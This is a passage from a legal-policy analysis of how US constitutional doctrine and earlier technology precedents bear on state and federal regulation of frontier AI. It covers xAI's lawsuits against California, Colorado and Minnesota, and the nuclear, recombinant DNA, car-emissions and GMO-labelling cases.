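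The Equal Protection Clause mentions only the states, but in 1954 the Supreme Court used the Fifth Amendment to apply the same principle to the federal government, in a case about segregated schools in Washington, D.C. The Court said it would be unthinkable for the Constitution to demand less of the federal government than of the states.

### Non-citizens

The clearest remaining exception concerns non-citizens. Arizona refused certain welfare benefits to non-citizens who had lived in the country for less than 15 years, and Pennsylvania limited a state-funded benefit to citizens. The Court struck down both rules in *Graham v. Richardson* (1971). It applied strict scrutiny because non-citizens cannot vote and are a minority that politics may fail to protect. It added that the states were intruding on federal control of immigration.

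Five years later, in *Mathews v. Diaz*, the Court unanimously let Congress deny some Medicare coverage to non-citizens unless they were permanent residents who had lived in the country for five years. It reasoned that decisions about non-citizens can affect relations with other countries and may have to change quickly, so judges should defer to Congress and the president. States don't conduct foreign policy, so they have little reason to treat someone from France differently from someone from another state.

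The deference does not extend to every federal official. On the same day as *Diaz*, the Court struck down a federal agency's rule that kept non-citizens out of most civil service jobs. The agency was responsible for efficient staffing, not foreign policy, and neither Congress nor the president had ordered the ban. President Gerald Ford then imposed the ban himself, and lower courts upheld it. States get more leeway when they exclude non-citizens from jobs closely tied to self-government, such as policing.

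These cases would matter if a legislature tried to protect model weights by barring foreign nationals from handling them. If California passed such a ban, the ban would probably have to meet strict scrutiny, at least for permanent residents. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether people on temporary visas, who include many AI researchers, get the same protection. If Congress passed the same ban, a court would probably defer to it. The three frontier laws do not distinguish between citizens and non-citizens, so this difference does not affect them.

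### Racial preferences, 1989 to 1995

For a short time the Court also applied different tests to state and federal racial preferences. Richmond, Virginia, required the main contractors on its building projects to subcontract at least 30 percent of each contract's value to minority-owned businesses. In *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989), the Court applied strict scrutiny and struck the programme down. To explain why Congress had been allowed a similar programme nine years earlier, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor pointed to section 5 of the Fourteenth Amendment, which gives Congress power to enforce equality against the states, while section 1 restrains the states. Justice Antonin Scalia added that a racial group can more easily gain control of a small government and use it against others. He drew on James Madison's argument that a large republic is less prone to oppression by a majority.

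In *Metro Broadcasting v. FCC* (1990), five justices applied only intermediate scrutiny to federal preferences for minority owners of broadcast stations. They emphasised that Congress had approved the policy and thought judges owed more respect to Congress than to a city council.

The Court closed the gap five years later in *Adarand Constructors v. Peña* (1995), holding by five votes to four that strict scrutiny applies to racial classifications by any government. A contractor had made the lowest bid to install guardrails on a federal road in Colorado, but lost the work because the main contractor received extra money for hiring businesses that the government presumed to be disadvantaged, partly because of their owners' race. O'Connor reasoned that equal protection belongs to individuals, and that a person who loses a contract because of race suffers the same injury whichever government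 made the rule. Justice John Paul Stevens argued in dissent that Congress represents the whole nation and has an enforcement power that states lack.

The Court kept different rules for state and federal treatment of non-citizens because the federal government conducts foreign relations and states do not. It dropped the separate test for race because greater trust in Congress was not enough to justify one.

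### Rosen's argument for tailoring

The legal scholar Mark Rosen thinks the Court abandoned such differences too easily. In *The Surprisingly Strong Case for Tailoring Constitutional Principles* (2005), he contrasts a "one-size-fits-all" approach, which gives a right the same content at every level of government, with "tailoring", which lets the content vary between levels. Rosen argues that governments differ in what they do and in the dangers they pose, so the same limit can affect a city and Congress differently. He adds that respected justices had favoured tailoring and that courts still use it in some areas.

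One of those justices was John Marshall Harlan. In 1957 the Court upheld two convictions for selling obscene material, one under federal law and one under California's, but Harlan would have upheld only the California one. He reasoned that if one state banned a novel by D. H. Lawrence, people could still read it elsewhere and other states could see whether the ban did any good, while a federal ban would keep the book from everyone.

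Harlan's reasoning depends on a state's law being easy to escape and having little effect in other states. It would fit a state ban on a chatbot feature that a company can switch off for that state's users, but not a state training rule that led a developer to change its model for everyone.

History supports those who favour a single standard. Southern states used their freedom from federal limits to deny Black citizens basic rights, and incorporation gave those citizens a remedy. A person who cannot afford to move also gains little from freedom in another state. Courts now follow *McDonald* and *Ramos*, so a developer could not win a free-speech case just because a state, rather than Congress, had passed the law.

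### TikTok and Texas

In 2025, the Supreme Court applied the same standard, intermediate scrutiny, to a federal law and a state law, and upheld both. *TikTok v. Garland* concerned a federal law that would shut the video app out of the American market unless its Chinese owner sold it. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* concerned a Texas law requiring pornography websites to check visitors' ages.

In *TikTok*, the Court assumed that the law burdened speech. It applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting data on about 170 million American users, a goal unrelated to what people said on the app. The law therefore had to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The justices gave "substantial respect" to the government's judgment about national security because the threat was changing and information about it was hard to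 obtain.

The Texas law did depend on content, because it covered only sites with a large share of sexual material unsuitable for children. Justice Clarence Thomas still chose intermediate scrutiny, since states may keep such material from children and the burden on adults was incidental. Three dissenting justices would have applied strict scrutiny, which the Court had applied to two earlier federal laws on online pornography. Thomas distinguished those laws because they had effectively banned speech to adults. The state law thus got more lenient review than the federal laws, but the level of government was not the reason.

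The Court clearly gave the federal government extra deference because of national security, but it is harder to tell whether this changed the result. Texas won without that deference, and a lower court had upheld the TikTok law even assuming strict scrutiny applied.

Montana offers a better comparison, because it passed its own ban on TikTok in 2023. A federal trial judge, Donald Molloy, also applied intermediate scrutiny but blocked the ban. He thought countering China was the federal government's job and that Montana had offered little evidence that the ban would protect its residents' data. The Supreme Court had not yet decided *TikTok*, and another judge might weigh the evidence differently now. But the two cases suggest that a state law can fail a test that a federal law passes, because the state cannot rely on the same interest.

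If Congress restricted the release of AI model weights to keep them from China's military, it could ask courts to respect its national security judgment, as the Supreme Court did in *TikTok*. Illinois would do better to defend such a rule as protection against crime and accidents than as a national security measure.

### When does a development rule regulate speech?

The First Amendment matters only if a rule restricts speech or forces someone to speak. A law on how guards protect a server room regulates conduct, so a court would ordinarily give it rational basis review. But a legislature cannot turn a speech restriction into a rule on conduct by describing it differently. California had banned compulsory staff meetings on political and religious subjects, including trade unions. *9th Circ. Ruling Puts Other Captive Audience Bans At Risk* (MacDonald and Rosenquist, 2026) reports that on October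 29, 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* that the ban likely violated the First Amendment. The Legal 500's *Ninth Circuit Holds That California’s Captive-Audience Ban Violates The First Amendment* (2026) explains that the court applied strict scrutiny because the law covered only meetings with certain messages.

A limit on training above 10^27 operations applies regardless of what a model outputs, so it looks like a rule on conduct. A ban on training with racist books would depend on the books' content and would be much harder to defend.

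Forced disclosure is more complicated. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the starting point when a government tells someone what to say, and few laws survive it.
- ***Central Hudson* review**, a form of intermediate scrutiny, applies to commercial speech such as advertising. The state must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
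- ***Zauderer* review** is the most lenient. It covers purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures that reasonably relate to a substantial interest and do not impose an undue burden.

Courts disagree about how far the last test extends. Some apply it to product information generally, while a minority of judges would confine it to correcting misleading advertisements. The requirement that a disclosure be "uncontroversial" has also become harder to meet. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* when California made anti-abortion pregnancy centres post notices about services that included abortion. The Ninth Circuit has since rejected warnings about cancer risks from acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the danger. The same court had earlier upheld a city's warning about radiation from mobile phones.

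Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 are the most useful for assessing the frontier laws. In the first, the court applied strict scrutiny and blocked a California rule that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech, misinformation and other disputed subjects. It suggested, however, that a state could require companies to disclose the moderation policies they already had. In the second, the court blocked a requirement that businesses assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful content, because it made them give opinions about other people's speech.

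SB 53's framework duty fits between these examples. A developer writes and publishes its own policy, much as a social media company might publish its moderation rules, which helps California. But the developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. Experts disagree about how large those risks are, so the developer could argue that the state is making it take a position in that dispute. California could answer that a statement about how a company tests whether its own model can help with weapons is much closer to product information than an opinion about hate speech is. California's answer seems better, particularly because the developer can state its own view of the risk.

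| Rule | What it probably regulates | Likely review |
|---|---|---|
| Secure model weights to a set standard | Conduct | Rational basis |
| Do not train above a compute threshold | Conduct | Rational basis, unless a court treats training as expression |
| Publish facts about training data | Commercial disclosure | *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* |
| Publish a safety framework | Probably commercial disclosure | The same, or strict scrutiny if it forces opinions |
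| Do not release model weights | Unsettled | Intermediate, if the rule targets what the weights can do |
| Do not generate certain answers or images | Possibly speech, judged by its content | Strict, unless the output is unprotected |

The last two rows are the least certain. In 2001 a federal appeals court treated a program that unlocked DVDs as speech. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted what the program did, and it upheld an order against posting the program. Model weights also do something when a computer runs them, but unlike source code, they convey almost nothing to a human reader.

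Courts have also not settled whether a model's output is speech, or whose speech it would be. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death. Another judge let California restrict social media feeds for children, telling Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms that predict what users will find interesting are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. The second ruling is only an indirect guide to how courts will treat chatbots, because a feed ranks posts that people wrote, while a chatbot produces new sentences.

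All these tests apply equally to Congress. A House bill described by Sokhansanj and Arnold would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules on training data. If it passed, a developer could bring the same free-speech claim that Elon Musk's xAI is now pursuing against California.

### *xAI v. Bonta*: describing the training data

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI that Californians can use to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information. xAI sued just before the law took effect, bringing claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It argued that the law forces it to speak, takes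 its trade secrets and is too vague to follow.

On March 4 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his order at length, including its discussion of the merits. Bernal concluded that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. Someone who wants medical answers may care whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI argued that California was really trying to change what models say by exposing biased data. Bernal found nothing in the statute to support that, and noted that the language xAI relied on came from a group supporting the bill.

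He then chose *Central Hudson* over the more lenient *Zauderer* test, although xAI had proposed *Zauderer*. He was inclined to think the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, but the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning if evidence showed that the summaries gave consumers little information or that California demanded more than it needed. That was not enough for an injunction, which requires a likelihood of success.

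The vagueness claim failed at this stage partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint. The trade-secret claim failed because xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough (PPC Land, 2026).

xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. On the other side, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares the summary to an ingredient label and asks for *Zauderer* review. It relies on a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision about drug-price reports, which recognised that a required report can be commercial speech even if it advertises nothing. The comparison with a label is fair for most of the 12 topics. It is weaker for the duty to explain how each dataset furthers the system's purpose, since that could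 reveal something about a developer's methods.

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). The court had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

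The court's reasoning will matter more for SB 53 than the result. If it applies *Zauderer*, states can defend most factual disclosures without much evidence. If it agrees with Bernal about *Central Hudson*, California might have to justify each part of a framework or transparency report. A ruling that xAI waited too long or would suffer no harm would settle neither question.

### The Colorado case ended without a ruling on the law

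On April 9, 2026, xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, which required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI made free-speech, vagueness and equal protection claims alongside a Commerce Clause claim. The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department relied only on equal protection.

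The department made two arguments. First, the act treated unequal results between racial or other groups as discrimination, even if nobody intended them. The department said this would push developers to adjust a model's results by race or sex. Second, the act exempted systems used solely to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which the department described as permission to discriminate.

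After *Adarand*, the first argument, that Colorado's rule forces companies to classify people by race, is hard to confine to states. Federal employment law also makes some unintentional differences in results unlawful, so employers could make much the same argument against it. Colorado would probably answer that a company can often fix a model without using anyone's race, by removing a poor predictor such as a postcode.

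xAI agreed to delay its request for an injunction until the state's attorney general had written rules under the act, and he agreed not to enforce it against xAI in the meantime. The court stayed the case in April, and Colorado replaced the law in May, so the lawsuit set no precedent.

### *xAI v. Ellison*: the cost of suing late

Minnesota's law against "nudification" restricts what an AI product can produce by barring companies from letting users turn a picture of an identifiable person into a realistic image of an intimate part that the original did not show. Penalties can reach $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. All but one of the 198 legislators who voted supported the bill, and the governor signed it on May 7, 2026.

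xAI, which offers the image generator Grok Imagine, sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. It called the law an overbroad ban on speech based on its content. The state has a strong interest in stopping these images. Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. But the law could still cover some protected expression. Minnesota's criminal code counts the inner thigh as an intimate part, so a realistic satirical picture of a senator in swimming trunks might be illegal.

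Because xAI challenges the whole law, it must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) also argues that any free-speech interest belongs to Grok's users, not to xAI.

On July 31, Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI a temporary order because it had waited nearly three months to sue. On September 4 he refused a longer injunction, reasoning that a company that genuinely feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner and that the public interest favoured the state. MPR News (2026) reported that he called the constitutional questions "complex" and left them for later.

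The delay was avoidable, since companies challenging Minnesota's ban on prediction markets, due to take effect the same day, had brought their cases in May and June. Minnesota also cited a recent Eighth Circuit decision that free-speech plaintiffs must separately prove irreparable harm, even if they are likely to win. If a developer challenges Illinois's audits, a judge will therefore probably ask when it first knew about them.

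On October 2 the Eighth Circuit nevertheless put the Minnesota law on hold during xAI's appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. Appeals courts normally consider the merits and the harm before granting such an order, so the judges may have found xAI's free-speech claim persuasive. But an order without reasons gives other courts almost no guidance.

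### Montana's right to compute

A state can also protect its residents from its own government more strongly than the federal constitution requires. Montana's Right to Compute Act, signed in April 2025, protects the private ownership and lawful use of computing resources. Under the act, government restrictions that infringe people's rights to property and free expression must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. This test is close to strict scrutiny, and it can apply to property rules that courts would ordinarily review only for a rational basis.

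If a Montana county banned training any model with more than 10^27 operations, a judge would probably apply only rational basis review under the federal constitution. Under the act, a data centre owner could argue that the county had to prove both that the ban was necessary and that testing or better security would not work. A duty to publish a safety framework is less likely to trigger the act, because the developer could still own and use its computers as before.

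The act's wording leaves it unclear whether every restriction on computing counts as an infringement of fundamental rights or whether the owner must first prove an infringement. The act still allows some AI regulation, because it accepts certain interests as compelling, including preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances from data centres. It also requires operators to have a risk management policy where an AI system controls critical infrastructure.

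The act binds Montana's state and local governments. It cannot bind Congress, because valid federal law overrides a state statute, or California, because Montana's legislature has no authority over other states. A developer that serves Californians from a data centre in Billings must still follow SB 53. The act does not fully bind Montana's own legislature, which can repeal it or pass a later law that makes an exception, so its main effect is likely to be on cities, counties and state agencies.

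Montana was the first state to pass such a law. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, has adopted a model bill based on the idea. Legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio introduced versions in 2025. New Hampshire's proposal included an amendment to the state constitution, which would need voters' approval but, unlike Montana's statute, would bind future legislatures.

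## Who regulated earlier frontier technologies?

Congress has had to decide before whether states may regulate a new and possibly dangerous technology. It displaced state rules on nuclear safety, let California keep its own standards for car emissions, and replaced Vermont's labels on genetically modified food with weaker federal ones. It never passed a law on recombinant DNA, so Cambridge, Massachusetts, continued to regulate the research locally. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment think tank, draws lessons from several such cases. It concludes that the argument for federal rules is strongest for the development of AI models and much weaker for most uses of AI.

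### Nuclear power and the safety motive

The federal government at first had a monopoly on nuclear technology. In 1954, Congress let private companies build reactors, but only under federal licences. Minnesota later tried to set a limit on radioactive releases from a plant at Monticello that was far stricter than the federal one. In *Northern States Power v. Minnesota* (1971), a federal appeals court held that only the federal government could regulate the plant's radiation hazards, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision without an opinion. Congress partly reversed this in 1977 by letting states set stricter limits on radioactive air pollution.

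States kept control over whether they needed a nuclear plant, what its electricity would cost and where it could be built. In 1976, California used that control to ban new plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court said that a ban meant to protect people from radiation would be invalid. It upheld California's ban because the state gave an economic reason. California argued that a reactor with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down, leaving customers to pay for replacement power. The justices declined to search for the legislators' true motive because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, and because California could have stopped new plants anyway by finding that it did not need them.

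Motive came up again in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019). A company wanted to mine an estimated 119 million pounds of uranium ore, reportedly the largest known deposit in the country, but Virginia had banned uranium mining. Federal law leaves mining on private land to the states and gives a federal commission control over processing the ore and storing the waste. The company argued that Virginia had really banned mining because it feared the processing and the waste, according to Route Fifty's *State's Ban on Uranium Mining Upheld by U.S. Supreme Court* (2019).

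Virginia Uranium lost six to three, but SCOTUSblog's *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* shows that the justices split into three equal groups. Justice Gorsuch wrote for three justices that Congress had left mining to the states and that judges should be wary of guessing at legislators' motives. Justice Ginsburg and two others agreed about mining but did not join the warning about motives. Chief Justice Roberts and two other dissenters thought Virginia could not use its power over mining to guard against dangers that only the federal government could regulate. Center for Progressive Reform's *Virginia's moratorium on uranium mining is not pre-empted* therefore treats the role of legislative purpose as unsettled.

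The law firm Morgan Lewis (2019) calls a rule like Virginia's a "bottleneck" law, because it regulates an earlier stage of an industry whose later stages the federal government controls. A ban on large data centres would be the AI equivalent. Suppose Congress gave one federal agency sole control over the safety of frontier models, and Illinois then refused permits for training centres because they would raise household electricity bills. Illinois could rely on *Pacific Gas and Electric*, even if some legislators had also warned about rogue AI.

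States also kept the power to award damages to victims. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal law did not bar punitive damages under Oklahoma law after plutonium contaminated a worker, although Oklahoma could not have set radiation safety rules for the plant. The FRONTIER Act would divide power similarly by preserving negligence claims.

AI training can move to another state more easily than mining or nuclear power can, which weakens the comparison. A mining company cannot take the ore with it, and a utility has to build within reach of its customers. A state that refused mines or reactors therefore kept them off its own territory and bore much of the economic cost in lost jobs or more expensive electricity, though an accident in a neighbouring state could still spread radiation across the border. Illinois would gain little safety by refusing data centres,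 because a developer could train its models in Texas and still serve customers in Chicago. The federal government also had most of the nuclear experts from the start, whereas private companies developed frontier AI and employ many of the people who understand it best.

### Cambridge and recombinant DNA

The first limits on recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms, came from scientists. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments until they understood the risks. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued safety guidelines on June 23, 1976, but the guidelines bound only institutions that received NIH funding.

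That same day the Cambridge city council held a hearing on a laboratory that Harvard planned to build for the work. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that something like a Frankenstein might crawl out of it, according to Cambridge Day (2026). Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) reported that the council voted 5–4 in July for a three-month moratorium on certain experiments. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

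The city asked a board of residents to judge the danger. None had experience in biological research, and they included a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would. In December they agreed that the research should go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. The council voted nine to none in February 1977 to make their proposals law.

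The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied the federal guidelines to every laboratory in the city, regardless of who funded it. Each institution had to write a manual of procedures, train its staff, check whether the organisms used in experiments were surviving in its workers, and report unusual illnesses. Experiments at the second-highest level of physical containment had to use bacteria weakened so that they would rarely survive outside the laboratory. The city banned experiments that the NIH classed as more hazardous. A new city committee reviewed research proposals and inspected laboratories. The fine was only $200 a day, but the city could also close a laboratory that broke the rules.

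The manual and the illness reports resemble the safety frameworks and incident reports in the frontier laws. Cambridge went further than those laws by setting technical limits.

Harvard and MIT could hardly leave Cambridge, but their scientists could work elsewhere. In 1978 Harvard's Walter Gilbert took his team to a military laboratory in England for experiments on the human insulin gene, because federal guidelines required a higher level of containment for them than Cambridge allowed. Moving to Boston might not have avoided local rules. The Harvard Crimson's *City Council to Review DNA Proposal* reported that Boston was considering mandatory rules of its own in 1981.

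Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA research in 1977 and 1978. Universities wanted a national rule that would displace local ones, while Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have let local governments set stricter rules. None of the bills passed. Scientists lobbied against them, new evidence made the research look safer, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines.

Cambridge kept its ordinance and extended it to large-scale commercial work in 1981, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. Eight other cities and two states passed their own laws on the research. Biogen, a genetic engineering company, opened its first American facility in Cambridge two years later, and 130 biotech companies now hold permits for biological research in the city. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, told Cambridge Day that the city's experience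 with oversight was part of the appeal. Harvard and MIT were probably a much bigger draw, but the rules did not drive the industry away.

Cambridge's regulation of laboratories is the closest precedent for local control of AI research itself. An escaped organism could have infected people far from Cambridge, yet the city regulated only the laboratories within its borders. A state that regulated only the training done within its borders would avoid most of the extraterritorial problems that SB 53 could face. But its rules would still change models that people use everywhere, while Cambridge's rules did not change how a laboratory in California worked.

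The fear of recombinant DNA also faded as researchers gained experience with weakened organisms and nobody fell ill. AI developers can test a model before releasing it, but good results provide less evidence about the next, more capable model. Most biologists followed the NIH's guidelines, though no federal statute required them to, because they needed its grants. Federal AI regulators lack this advantage because frontier developers raise most of their money privately. The federal government's main financial influence over them comes from contracts.

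### California's emissions waiver

California began limiting car exhaust in the early 1960s because of smog over Los Angeles. Carmakers opposed the rules, then argued that California was a special case that other states need not copy. As Fu and Phillips-Robins recount, the industry asked for national standards only when states such as New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own. Congress authorised federal limits in 1965 and overrode state limits in 1967, but it let California apply for a waiver to set stricter ones.

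*California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, an opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, explains how California gets a federal waiver to set its own vehicle standards. The state must first find that its standards, taken together, protect health at least as well as the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may then refuse a waiver only if that finding is arbitrary, if the state does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or if the standards are inconsistent with the federal act, for instance because they leave carmakers too little time to comply. The agency has granted more than 100 waivers and refused one outright only once.

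Since 1977, other states have been able to copy California's standards, but they may not write their own. Manufacturers therefore build either "federal cars" or "California cars", according to Mondaq's *Clearing The Air*. By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of the standards, and California's regulators estimated that states following them accounted for about 40 percent of new car registrations. Carmakers can hardly leave so large a market, and many build all their cars to the stricter standard, according to Grist's *Under Trump, California's clean car rules are essential — and vulnerable*. When the EPA withdrew part of a waiver in 2019, Ford, Honda and three other carmakers agreed with California to keep cutting emissions anyway, partly because they had already invested in cleaner models.

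Ohio and other states argued that Congress could not constitutionally give California a power it denied them. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2024, and the Supreme Court later reversed the decision on other grounds.

The system is more vulnerable to politics than to that constitutional objection. In February 2025 the EPA sent Congress three waivers, including the one that let California phase out sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. The agency called them "rules" because the Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel an agency's rule without a Senate filibuster and bars the agency from issuing a similar one. The EPA had always treated waivers as orders, which the act does not cover. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on such questions, and the Senate's parliamentarian both agreed that the waivers were not rules under the act. Congress revoked them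 anyway, and President Trump signed the resolutions on June 12, 2025.

California and ten other states sued the same day. The Congressional Review Act limits what courts can review, and in February 2026 the judge said some of the states' claims faced "a significant challenge" (Atkins, 2026, *Calif. EV Waiver Fight Faces 'Significant' Hurdles, Judge Says*). The Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States* listed no ruling on the merits as of late October.

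California has done better in a second case. In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, the oldest from 2009. On September 2 Judge Beryl Howell ordered the agency not to treat them as rules while the lawsuit continues. *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ* (Goldberg, 2026) reported that the administration appealed and argued that Howell had intruded on Congress's authority.

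Howell accepted that she could not stop Congress from voting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California rules on air pollution from ships under challenge* (2026). The House voted in September to revoke a waiver for California's limits on pollution from ships in port. The Senate followed on December 3 by 51 to 46, according to Incumbent's *H.J. Res. 210* (2026). LAist's *Senate votes to revoke California rule that cuts pollution from ships* (2026) reported that the decision then went to the president and that California was likely to sue if he signed.

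Another federal lawsuit could do more lasting damage to California's authority. The Trump administration argues that the state's limits on greenhouse gases are illegal because they indirectly regulate fuel economy, a federal subject. Grist reports that federal judges have rejected this argument before but that the Supreme Court has never ruled on it. For now, California still enforces its earlier car standards.

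Congress could adapt the system to AI by setting a federal standard and letting other states adopt California's law as the only alternative. Developers would face at most two sets of rules, and California could keep experimenting. But the stricter rule would usually govern everywhere, because developers can't vary a model by state as easily as carmakers can vary their fleets. California's smog gave it an unusually strong local reason to set its own car standards. An AI catastrophe could strike any state, so California would have to base its claim to special treatment on its earlier legislation and its concentration of AI laboratories.

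### Vermont's food labels

Connecticut and Maine passed laws in 2013 and 2014 that would require labels on genetically modified food only if enough other states joined them. Vermont's 2014 law had no such condition and took effect on July 1, 2016. Vermont has about 0.2 percent of the American population, so national food companies could have afforded to lose its sales. But they sold through regional distributors and could not easily keep packages meant for New Hampshire out of Vermont. Kellogg and Mars joined General Mills in labelling nationwide, while Coca-Cola warned that some of its slower-selling products might temporarily disappear from Vermont's shops.

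The industry also sued, but in 2015 a federal trial judge, Christina Reiss, refused to block Vermont's labels for genetically engineered food. She applied the lenient *Zauderer* test for factual disclosures. She also doubted that Vermont could stop companies from calling such food "natural". The companies' appeal became moot on July 29, 2016, when President Barack Obama signed a federal labelling law that bars states from requiring anything different.

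Fu and Phillips-Robins think Congress had reasons to act on labels for genetically modified food besides Vermont being alone in requiring them. Most experts agreed that the food carried no additional risk, and many thought a prominent label would confuse shoppers. About half the states also had similar bills or ballot measures pending. If those experts were right, people in other states paid part of the cost of Vermont's labels without getting safer food.

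The frontier laws have similar economics, since one safety framework, like one label, can serve the whole country. The evidence of danger differs, because there is no broad consensus that frontier models add no risk. Congress would also find it politically harder to displace California's law than Vermont's, because California has 52 House members and Vermont has one.

### Do Carnegie's lessons hold?

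Fu and Phillips-Robins identified three main reasons why Congress has displaced state laws on new technologies: to prevent conflicting rules, to keep one state from setting policy for the whole country, and to use federal expertise. They thought the case for federal rules was strongest for model development because it is a national industry with high fixed costs and fairly uniform products, and because the federal government was building expertise in its security risks. But in September 2025 they saw no need for sweeping preemption and suggested that Congress might begin with transparency rules.

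Events since then mostly support their reading of the states. Colorado, their strongest example of a possible outlier, has replaced its law, and New York dropped a proposed ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable" risk. Illinois's audits go beyond transparency but do not conflict with the other frontier laws. Carmakers in 1967 had more reason to fear conflicting standards than frontier developers do now.

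The study also found that Congress rarely displaces state law without replacing it with a federal rule, and that major preemption laws have usually had support from both parties. The Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium fits that pattern. The study's claim that *Murphy* forbids any moratorium without a federal scheme is too strong, because courts have not settled that question.

The study's claim that Congress can act quickly is less convincing. Vermont is the best example of this, but the study mostly examines technologies on which Congress did act, and those cases cannot show how often it fails to. Congress debated recombinant DNA for two years without passing a law, and it has not passed a federal counterpart to SB 53.

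The federal advantage in expertise has also varied by technology. Federal officials knew far more than the states about reactors, but the first federal car standards borrowed heavily from California's. Cambridge's residents wrote workable rules by adding local inspections to technical rules taken from the NIH. A state could likewise borrow federal tests for AI models and check that developers had run them. The federal advantage is clearest for risks that officials can assess only with classified information, such as some involving biological weapons. Fu and Phillips-Robins themselves warn that a single federal regulator can become a bottleneck, a common criticism of the nuclear and drug agencies.

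Even if model development needs federal rules, Congress would have to decide what to leave to the states. The effect on Illinois's audits would depend on which of the earlier divisions of federal and state power Congress followed.

| Settlement | Equivalent for frontier AI | Could Illinois keep its audits? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Only federal officials regulate model safety; states control land use, electricity and compensation | No, because their purpose is safety |
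| Recombinant DNA | Federal guidelines bind developers that take federal money; states and cities may add rules | Yes |
| Car emissions | A federal standard and California's, which other states may copy | Only if California adopted them too |
| Modified food | One federal rule on disclosure and audits | Only if they matched the federal ones |

The car settlement comes closest to a compromise between one national rule and fifty state ones, and carmakers operated under it for half a century. If Congress copies the settlement for AI, it could avoid another fight over waivers by approving California's law directly in the statute. The state would then not need permission from a federal agency that might later try to revoke it.

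## How do other federations and the European Union assign such powers?

The American Constitution does not mention nuclear power, genetic engineering or AI, so Congress regulates new technologies mainly through its general power over interstate commerce. The German and Brazilian constitutions name some technologies and specify who may regulate them. Canadian judges apply a test to decide whether a problem has become national. The European Union regulates AI through its power over trade between its members. In Canada, Germany and the EU, the central authority may have to convince a court that a problem needs a common rule, which American courts rarely require of Congress.

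### Canada's national-concern test

Canada's Constitution Act, 1867, gives the federal Parliament and the provinces separate lists of subjects. The provinces control property and civil rights, which include most business regulation. Parliament can also legislate for "peace, order, and good government" on matters outside the provinces' lists. Under the national-concern doctrine, judges can use this clause to put a subject permanently under federal control.

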